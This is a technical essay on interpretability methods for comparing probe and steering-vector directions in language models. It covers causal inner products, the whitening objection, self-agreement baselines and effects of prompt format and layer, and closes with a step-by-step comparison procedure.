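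In Gemma-3-4B, they steered verbs towards the third person after a sentence ending in "to build and". Adding the probe directly moved much of the probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way. Their method moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". It also preserved unrelated probabilities better across their other tests. When the direction was a difference of mean activations, adding it directly often worked well too, which makes sense because such a difference is already a displacement.

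When the model is confident, M can't be inverted reliably. For example, if nearly all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", M contains almost no information about the direction from "father" to "mother". Park, Nief and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the identity to M. They solve the equation iteratively, which takes about nkd operations for n iterations (they suggest 20), k tokens and d dimensions, instead of kd² + d³. For a model of GPT-2's size, that is roughly 40 times fewer. They leave intermediate layers, where most steering takes place, to future work.

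### The shortest vector with the same effect

The Jacobian also suggests a canonical representative for steering vectors. Among all the vectors with the same first-order effect as v, we can pick the shortest. To find it, split v into a part v₀ in the null space of J and a part v₁ perpendicular to it. Every vector with the same effect has the form v₁ + v₀ + n, where n is in the null space, and its squared length is

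‖v₁‖² + ‖v₀ + n‖².

The minimum is at n = −v₀, so the shortest vector is v₁. It is unique and equals J⁺Jv, where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J. In the example, (1, 0, 3) and (1, 0, −3) both become (1, 0, 0), while (0, 1, 3) becomes (0, 1, 0).

Unlike the difference of means, v₁ has the same first-order effect as the vector it represents. To find a representative for several prompts, we stack their Jacobians, which leaves only the null space that all the prompts share. If that null space contains only the zero vector, as it may in a real model, the procedure returns v itself.

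A useful version has to discard weak directions as well. One option is to minimise the average of ‖Jx − Jv‖² plus λ‖x‖², which gives

x = (M + λI)⁻¹Mv, with M = E[JᵀJ].

This multiplies the component of v along each eigenvector of M by m/(m + λ), where m is the eigenvalue. Components with m well above λ stay almost unchanged, and those with m well below it nearly disappear. Suppose M has eigenvalues 1, 0.0001 and 0 along the three axes. Removing only the null-space component turns (1, 1, 3) and (1, −1, 3) into (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), whose cosine is 0. Applying the multiplication with λ = 0.01 instead gives a cosine of 0.9998, because the second coordinate shrinks to a hundredth the size of the first.

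But λ is now an arbitrary setting, and a canonical representative was supposed to avoid arbitrary choices. For comparing two vectors alone, the effect-based cosine is simpler, since it gives weak directions little weight without a threshold. The representative is more useful for steering, because a shorter vector with the same effect moves the activation less.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, choose M so that concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. They also work with the final activation h, where the logit of a token y is hᵀγ_y and γ_y is the token's unembedding vector. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore

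hᵀ(γ_queen − γ_king).

This makes the difference between the two unembedding vectors a probe for the change from male to female. If "woman" minus "man" and the differences for other such pairs point in the same direction, that direction w is the concept's reading direction.

Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other. English-to-French and male-to-female are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be French and Russian at once. An inner product wᵀMz is causal if it is zero whenever w and z are the reading directions of two causally separable concepts.

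Such an M also converts reading directions into steering vectors. The ideal steering vector v for a concept with reading direction w changes that concept and no concept separable from it. So vᵀw must be positive, and vᵀz must be zero for the reading direction z of every separable concept. The vector Mw meets both conditions, and it is the only direction that does if w and the separable concepts' reading directions span the whole space. Yao and colleagues showed that any conversion between the two types of vector needs extra information, which an inner product supplies.

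In the earlier example, "cat" and "happy" had representation vectors (1, 0) and (3, 1), and probes (1, −3) and (0, 1). The ordinary cosine between the probes was −0.95. If M is the matrix with rows (10, 3) and (3, 1), it maps each probe to the representation vector for the same concept, and the cosine between the probes under M is 0.

#### Estimating the inner product

Finding M directly would require thousands of known concepts. Park, Choe and Veitch instead assume that, for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated. Learning that a random word is French, for instance, should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. In symbols, the steering vectors v and v′ of two separable concepts satisfy vᵀCov(γ)v′ = 0, where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. This leads to the choice

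M = Cov(γ)⁻¹,

which is a causal inner product if the assumption holds. It is easy to compute from the model's weights, with no prompts or labels.

Other choices of M are possible, however. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the reading directions of two separable concepts, any diagonal M with positive entries makes them perpendicular. With entries 1 and c, the cosine between (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 1/√(1 + c), which is 0.71 at c = 1 and 0.32 at c = 9. Every causal inner product makes the same separable concepts perpendicular, but the other cosines depend on the choice of M. Park, Choe and Veitch say they have no principle for choosing it.

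They tested the inner product on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, including verb forms, capitalisation and language pairs. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular. The exceptions were mostly related concepts, such as different verb forms. Capitalisation also had an inner product noticeably different from zero with most of the language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns.

They then steered with Cov(γ)⁻¹w. After "Long live the", the male-to-female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and left those of "King" against "king" almost unchanged. At the last layer, this follows from the same inner products, so it isn't separate behavioural evidence. The change in the log-odds of "King" against "king" is α times the causal inner product between w and the difference of their unembedding vectors, so if that product is near zero, steering must leave the log-odds almost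 unchanged.

In their later paper with Nief, the same researchers argue against relying on log-odds alone, because steering can leave the odds between two words unchanged while moving most of the probability to a third.

#### The objection that whitening makes everything orthogonal

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that the near-orthogonality is largely automatic. Using M = Cov(γ)⁻¹ is the same as whitening the unembedding vectors and then taking ordinary cosines. Whitening is a linear transformation that gives the vectors equal variance in every direction and removes correlations between their coordinates.

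Golechha and colleagues mainly criticize a follow-up by Park and colleagues, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which found orthogonal directions for nested categories such as "animal" and "mammal". Using the same code and Gemma-2B, Golechha and colleagues found similar patterns where they should not exist. Words for joy were spread around zero along the sadness direction, although one might expect negative values. Categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", also looked orthogonal, as did animal categories after the researchers replaced the trained unembedding matrix with a random one.

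The mathematics supports them. Let x₁, …, x_k be the whitened unembedding vectors of the k tokens. By construction, the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ is the identity matrix. It follows that the average squared length is d, and so is the average of (xᵢᵀxⱼ)² over all pairs. If the vectors have roughly equal lengths and k is much larger than d, the typical cosine between two tokens is therefore about

√d / d = 1/√d.

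This holds for any unembedding matrix, trained or not. For LLaMA-2-7B, with 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.015. So finding that most whitened directions are nearly perpendicular is not evidence that the model represents the concepts separately.

The result for joy and sadness is a weaker objection. An invertible linear map sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, so whitening can't make two exactly opposite directions perpendicular. But words for joy and sadness both describe emotions, so there is no strong reason to expect their vectors to be opposite. A reader of the forum version raised another problem that affects both sides. The average for a parent category includes the words of its subcategories, so part of the pattern in the plots follows from how the axes were built.

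One of Park, Choe and Veitch's tests avoids the objection. For each word pair, they computed the concept's direction from all its other pairs and measured how well the omitted pair aligned with it. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the omitted pairs aligned much better than random word pairs did (the exception was the change from a thing to its part). Whitening random vectors would not produce this alignment. The larger inner products between related concepts are also informative, because whitening produces near-zero values by default.

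How much the causal inner product differs from the ordinary one depends on the model. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) averaged activation differences in LLaMA-2 chat models after dividing each by its length. Measuring length in the ordinary way or with Cov(γ) gave almost the same directions. Nguyen and Leng attribute this to the singular values of the centred unembedding matrix, which lie in a narrow range if the top and bottom 1 per cent are excluded. If all the singular values were equal, the causal and ordinary cosines would be identical. But the comparison is a weak test of how much the two inner products differ, because Cov(γ) only changed the weight of each difference in the average.

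The objection matters most for studies that draw conclusions from values near zero. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) computes causal inner products between pairs of concepts and treats values near zero as a sign of approximate separability. To support that reading, the values would have to be closer to zero than those for made-up concepts built from the same number of random word pairs.

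## Comparing directions taken from different inputs and outputs

Researchers often compare directions from different contrast sets, for example to test whether a model represents truth the same way in two tasks. The two extractions can differ in their prompts, layer, token position, target outputs, and method. Any of these differences can raise or lower the cosine even if the concept stays the same.

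### Shared and private components

Suppose that two contrast sets isolate unrelated concepts, whose directions a and b are perpendicular unit vectors. In both sets, the positive examples also happen to be longer texts than the negative ones. Both extracted directions then contain the same nuisance component:

u = a + kn and v = b + kn,

where n is a unit vector perpendicular to a and b. The product uᵀv is k², and both vectors have length √(1 + k²), so their cosine is

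k² / (1 + k²).

The cosine is 0.2 at k = 0.5, 0.5 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 2. If the longer texts were the positive examples in one set and the negative examples in the other, the cosine at k = 2 would be −0.8. Collecting more data of the same kind would not change these values.

A nuisance that only one direction contains lowers the cosine instead. If a and b have cosine c, and each extracted direction also has a private component of length p, perpendicular to everything else, the cosine is

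(c + k²) / (1 + k² + p²).

With c = 1, k = 0 and p = 3, two directions for the same concept have a cosine of only 0.1. Private components include sampling error, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and the effect of a particular prompt format, which doesn't.

### Emotion directions in a speech model

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* compares emotion directions in Moshi, a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. Each direction is the mean activation on recordings with one emotion minus the mean on neutral recordings.

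Subtracting the same neutral mean from each emotion's mean makes the directions similar by itself. If the means for anger, surprise and neutral speech are perpendicular unit vectors, the directions for anger and surprise have a cosine of 0.5, because the neutral mean acts as a shared component with k = 1. With m equally distinct groups, subtracting the average of all the groups instead gives a cosine of −1/(m − 1), which is −0.25 for five groups.

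#### Self-agreement as a reference point

Self-agreement, the cosine between two directions for the same concept taken from disjoint halves of the data, is a better reference than zero. Anger's self-agreement at layer 24 (0.65) was only slightly higher than its cosine with surprise (0.60). Happiness was similar, with a self-agreement of 0.60 and a cosine of 0.59 with surprise. Only sadness had a self-agreement well above its highest cosine with another emotion, by 0.58.

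If the disagreement between halves is independent noise, we can estimate the cosine between the noise-free directions for concepts A and B as

cos(A₁, B₂) / √(cos(A₁, A₂) × cos(B₁, B₂)),

where the subscripts denote the two halves. If the surprise direction is about as reproducible as the other two, this gives between 0.92 and 0.98 for both pairs.

The paper's estimate that shared speakers account for about a third of the similarity between emotions is probably too high. It is based on how much the cosines between emotions drop when the directions are built from disjoint halves of the speakers instead of all ten. Each half has only five speakers, so its directions are noisier, which also lowers the cosines. If a direction from five speakers has a self-agreement of 0.65, one from ten should have about 2 × 0.65/(1 + 0.65) = 0.79. The extra noise alone would then lower the cosines by about 18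 per cent, roughly half of the observed drop.

Although the directions were similar, a linear probe at the same layer distinguished anger from surprise with 88 per cent accuracy on new speakers. These results are compatible because the neutral mean cancels when we subtract one direction from the other, which leaves the difference between anger and surprise. Contrasting two concepts directly is therefore a better test of whether a model distinguishes them than comparing each with a third group.

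Steering was less specific. An emotion classifier gave speech steered towards anger an average probability of 0.18 for anger and 0.33 for happiness. It gave speech steered towards surprise 0.14 for surprise and 0.46 for happiness. Speech steered towards sadness, whose direction was distinct, averaged 0.65 for sadness.

#### Removing what the emotions share

The paper then tried to separate the emotions by removing their shared direction, which it estimated as the first principal component of the four emotion directions. This changed the cosine between anger and happiness at layer 24 from 0.69 to −0.56.

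Removing a shared direction estimated from the same vectors being compared makes their cosines negative almost automatically, so the negative value doesn't mean that the model represents anger and happiness as opposites. If three vectors of equal length all have the same cosine with each other, removing their common direction leaves three parts that add up to zero, and each pair then has a cosine of exactly −0.5. Anger, happiness and surprise are close to this case, since each had a cosine of 0.89 to 0.94 with the shared direction, while sadness had a cosine of only 0.25 in absolute value.

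The shared direction was also not just a nuisance. The paper steered with several versions of each vector, all rescaled to the same length:

| Share of the common component kept in the anger vector | Probability of anger | Probability of happiness |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 0% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Removing half of the component made anger more likely than happiness. Removing all of it left a vector that hardly produced anger, so the component must contain part of what makes speech sound angry. For surprise, removing any of the component made steering worse.

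A small change in direction can also matter a lot. At layer 24, the anger vector with half of the shared component has a cosine of about 0.95 with the original, but it reverses which of the two emotions is more likely.

### Prompts and token positions

*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of prompt format most clearly. Braun and colleagues extracted difference-of-means directions from layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each set, they tried seven prompt formats, which used different combinations of an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, and a "prefilled" answer already attached to the question.

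Prefilling also changes the token position. Braun and colleagues recorded the activation at the answer token when the answer was prefilled, and at the end of the prompt when it wasn't. The activation at the answer token can contain information about which answer was prefilled, while the activation at the end of the prompt can contain information about which answer the model is about to produce. The contrast between positive and negative prompts changes too, because without a prefilled answer they differ only in their instructions or examples.

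| Formats compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.07 to 0.86 |
| Four with a prefilled answer | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| Three without | 0.32 to 0.44 |

No cosine within either group is below 0.25, so the lowest value, 0.07, must come from a pair with one format from each group. The highest values, 0.61 and above, are between prefilled formats that also have an instruction, worked examples or both.

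Sampling error can't explain the low cosines. With 200 to 500 examples, two vectors from the same format had a cosine above 0.99, whereas with 5 to 30 they varied widely. This is what we should expect even if the individual examples disagree considerably. If the differences between paired activations have equal lengths and an average cosine of ρ with each other, the means of two separate samples of n pairs have a cosine of about

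nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

At ρ = 0.3, self-agreement is 0.68 for five pairs and 0.99 for 250. A self-agreement of 0.99 therefore shows only that the average is precise, not that the examples share one clear direction or that another format would give the same result.

If every format added a format-specific component of equal length to the same behaviour direction, a cosine of 0.07 would mean that the format-specific components are about 3.6 times as long as the shared component. At a cosine of 0.86, they would be 0.4 times as long.

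Braun and colleagues measured the effect of steering as the change in the logit of the desired answer relative to the other answer. All seven formats had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly the best. But steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, and some formats had a negative average effect on the six least steerable datasets. Two formats with similar averages over all the datasets therefore may not affect the same questions in the same way.

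The steering vectors worked better on datasets where the individual activation differences pointed in similar directions. In his thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) attributes unreliable steering to behaviours that a single direction approximates poorly. For such behaviours, the cosine between two average directions compares mixtures of different shifts, and those mixtures may depend on the prompts.

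### Layers

All layers share the coordinates of the residual stream, but each layer adds its output to the activation, so the same concept can have a different direction at each layer.

Suppose a layer adds three times the first coordinate to the second. A difference of (1, 0) before this layer becomes (1, 3) after it. Their cosine is only 0.32, although steering with (1, 0) before the layer has the same effect as steering with (1, 3) after it. To compare steering vectors from different layers, researchers can add the earlier vector, record how the activation changes at the later layer, and compare that change with the later vector.

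Nguyen and colleagues compared steering vectors for four kinds of planted hint on GPQA: a professor's opinion, metadata containing the answer, grading code, and a tip from unauthorised access. They first took a difference of means for each hint at its own layer, selected using a probe (layers 15, 12, 7 and 41 in Gemma-3-12B). The vectors for the professor, the metadata and the unauthorised tip had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other, while the grading-code vector had cosines of −0.13 to −0.20 with the rest. When they rebuilt all four vectors at layer 24, the average cosine was 0.88. In the 4B model, the average rose from −0.09 to 0.88.

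The extraction method changed along with the layers, so we can't conclude that mismatched layers had hidden a common direction. The vectors at separate layers came from the model's own responses, which another language model had labelled by whether they mentioned the hint. The vectors at the common layer came from templates that either mentioned or ignored the hint.

One pair in the 4B model suggests that the layer was not the main factor. Its vectors for metadata and grading code came from layers 32 and 33 and had a cosine of only 0.05, compared with 0.95 at the common layer. A one-layer difference is unlikely to explain that gap, even near the end of the model. The templates' similar wording may have given all the vectors a shared component, while the labelled responses probably added more noise. For the professor hint, the two methods' vectors at the same layer had a cosine of 0.80 in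 the 12B model, 0.26 in the 4B model and −0.01 in Qwen3.5-9B.

Rebuilding the response-based vectors at the common layer would distinguish between the two explanations. The original layers were also nearly arbitrary, because the probes used to select them had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.70, even on the test data used for selection.

The vectors' effects on behaviour didn't closely track their cosines. For the professor hint in the 12B model, the vector from a set of reasoning puzzles (BBH) had a cosine of only 0.04 with the MMLU vector, but it still made the model acknowledge the hint more often on MMLU. These vectors came from layers 3 and 10, so the difference in layers may partly explain the low cosine.

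Across all three models, a vector's effect on a new dataset had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of that dataset's own vector, but only 0.22 with the first vector's effect on the dataset it came from. The 0.97 is somewhat inflated because both effects were measured with the same test questions and unsteered responses. It fell to 0.75 when Nguyen and colleagues measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, though much of that drop comes from the smaller samples. A vector's effect therefore depends more on the dataset it is applied to than on the dataset it came from. This makes successful transfer weak evidence of a common direction, unless random vectors of the same length fail to produce the effect.

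### Target outputs

Steering vectors trained by gradient descent are the hardest to compare, because training barely constrains the components that have little effect on the output. Those components depend instead on the starting point, the optimiser and the number of steps.

Suppose that a trained vector is the sum of a learned part t and a part r left over from its random starting point, that the two are perpendicular, and that they have equal lengths. The cosine between two such vectors then depends heavily on whether the training runs began at the same point:

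| | Different starting points | Same starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Identical learned parts | 0.5 | 1 |
| Perpendicular learned parts | 0 | 0.5 |

The component r lowers the cosine between two training runs that start from different points, because each run has its own r, but raises it when they start from the same point and share r. A cosine of 0.5 could therefore mean that both runs reached the same solution or that they reached unrelated ones.

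Nguyen and colleagues trained steering vectors with several hundred target texts, using a method that Dunefsky and Cohan developed in 2025 for training on a single example. One vector made the model more likely to produce sentences acknowledging a particular hint. The other had a single target, a general resolution to consider the hints in the problem. Both vectors used the same prompts and layer. Their cosine was 0.39 in Gemma-3-4B, 0.23 in Qwen3.5-9B and 0.43 in Gemma-3-12B.

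These values are far above the random baseline of about 0.02, so the vectors have something in common. It is much harder to tell whether their differences are meaningful. Some of the difference is functional, because the targets contain different words and each vector has to make its own words more likely. But some may come from components with little effect, such as what remains of their starting values. The vectors started at length 1 and could grow to length 5. At length 5, the starting vector accounts for at most about 4 per cent of the squared length, so it could hardly explain such low cosines. At length 1.4, it could account for half.

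The comparison lacks a baseline, which would be the cosine between two vectors trained on the same target with different starting points and examples. If this baseline were also about 0.4, changing the target would have made no measurable difference. If it were 0.95, the change of target would explain most of the disagreement between the vectors.

### Truthfulness probes from different tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. They used seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Their main results are for the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, at the token that ends the answer.

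Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues describe as near-orthogonal. They single out one exception, the probes for the general-knowledge datasets TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which had a cosine above 0.7. They conclude that language models have several irreconcilable "geometries of truth" that depend on the task. "Near-orthogonal" is misleading for values close to 0.5, because the cosine between random directions in this 3,584-dimensional space has a standard deviation of only 0.017.

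#### What the penalty could explain

Azizian and colleagues used logistic regression probes with a ridge penalty that they tuned separately for each dataset. Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that very different penalties alone could in principle lower the cosine below 0.5, though similar tasks probably wouldn't need such different penalties. Sampling error lowers the cosines further. Comparing two probes trained on disjoint halves of one task's data would show how much of the dissimilarity is not due to differences between tasks.

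The evidence from sparse probes is weaker. Azizian and colleagues trained probes with a sparsity penalty and found that most pairs shared less than 15 per cent of their coordinates, with no loss of accuracy. But when coordinates are similar, trivial differences in the data may determine which ones a sparse probe uses, even between two samples from the same task. The overlap also depends on the axes, which are arbitrary in the residual stream.

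#### What the transfer tests add

Transfer tests avoid most of these problems, because they measure how well a probe classifies answers from another task, whatever its direction. Probes transferred well among the general-knowledge datasets but poorly to and from biology and mathematics. Training on six tasks and testing on the seventh also gave much lower accuracy than training on the seventh itself. A more flexible network trained on the same six tasks did no better, so the failure is not just a limitation of linear probes. The poor transfer is solid evidence that the classifiers function differently. The ordinary cosine explained only 35 per cent of the variation in transfer performance.

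However, the tests don't show that correctness itself has a different direction in each task. As in the earlier example with two datasets, probes can fail to transfer just because the noise differs, even if the class difference is the same. Comparing the difference of means from each task, and testing whether it transfers to the others, would help distinguish this explanation from a real change in the concept's direction.

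Azizian and colleagues also tried to build a probe for each task as a weighted sum of the other six probes, with weights fitted to that task's data. These combined probes did worse than an ordinary probe for the task, so the best direction lay outside the space spanned by the other six. This test has the same limitation, because if each probe cancels the noise of its own task, we shouldn't expect a combination of six probes to cancel the noise of the seventh task.

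Another of their results counts against the word "irreconcilable". A single linear probe trained on all seven tasks was only slightly less accurate than seven separate probes, and so was the simple sum of the seven. One direction can evidently detect correct answers reasonably well in all seven tasks, if the training data includes every task. Azizian and colleagues interpret the sum's success as support for orthogonality, since overlapping directions would interfere with one another. But adding seven identical probes would also work, because the sum would be longer but point in the same direction.

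#### Emotion vectors that transfer

Directions for emotions in text are more consistent across datasets. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, extracted a vector for each of six emotions from several datasets, including tweets, dialogues and descriptions of events. They report high cosines between the vectors from different datasets. They also tested whether a text with a given emotion scored higher on that emotion's vector than a text with a different emotion. Vectors from one dataset lost little accuracy on the others.

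Here the cosines and the transfer test agree, so the vectors probably capture something common to all the datasets, though it could be broader than the emotion in question. For example, a vector that measured only how positive a text sounds would still score happy texts above sad, angry, fearful or disgusted ones. Distinguishing between similar emotions, such as anger and disgust, would be a stricter test.

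### A procedure for comparing directions

1. **Use the same method, layer and token position for both directions.** The prompt format should also be the same unless it is the subject of the comparison. If the best layers differ, researchers can report the cosine at several common layers, or carry the earlier vector forward through the model. For trained vectors, the starting length, the number of steps and the maximum length should match too.

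2. **Measure self-agreement on disjoint halves.** The split should follow whatever the conclusion is supposed to generalise over. Braun and colleagues' vectors had a self-agreement above 0.99 across random samples of questions, but changing the prompt format could lower the cosine to 0.07. A claim about anger in general needs halves with different speakers, and a claim about a behaviour in general needs different prompt formats. Trained vectors also need different starting points. Cosines between concepts should come from opposite halves as well, so that the two directions have no examples in common.

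3. **Remove shared components.** The best way is to balance the contrast sets so that the nuisance cancels. Otherwise, researchers can estimate its direction from separate examples that differ only in the nuisance, and remove it from both vectors. They should then measure self-agreement again. If a direction is 90 per cent signal and 10 per cent noise by squared length, and the nuisance accounts for 80 of the 90 points, what remains is half noise and has a self-agreement of only 0.5.

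4. **Choose the inner product that fits the claim.** A claim that two probes classify alike calls for a cosine weighted by the covariance of stated test data, and a claim that two steering vectors have the same effect calls for one based on their effects. Self-agreement and the random baseline need the same inner product.

5. **Confirm the result by transfer or by effect.** For probes, this means testing each one on the other's data. For steering vectors, it means comparing both with the unsteered model and with random vectors of the same length, on the same prompts and at the same level of side effects.

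After these steps, a cosine is high if it is close to the self-agreement of the two directions, and low if it is close to the value for unrelated directions. What it supports depends on the functional test:

| Cosine | Function | Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Same | The directions are interchangeable for the tested use. They may still reflect a broader property than the intended concept. | Maheswaran and Desarkar's emotion vectors |
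| High | Different | The small part in which the directions differ has a large effect, so neither can replace the other. | The anger vector before and after removing half of the shared component |
| Low | Same | The low cosine is not evidence of two mechanisms. The directions may share a small effective component or reach the same result in different ways. | Braun and colleagues' prompt formats, judged by their average effect |
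| Low | Different | The directions do different jobs. For probes, the reason may be different noise rather than a different concept. | Azizian and colleagues' probes for biology and mathematics |

Two orthogonal directions may interact even if they have different effects. Wollschläger and colleagues reported in 2025 that orthogonal directions need not act independently under intervention. Independence therefore has to be tested separately, for example by steering with both vectors at once and checking whether each still has the effect it has alone.
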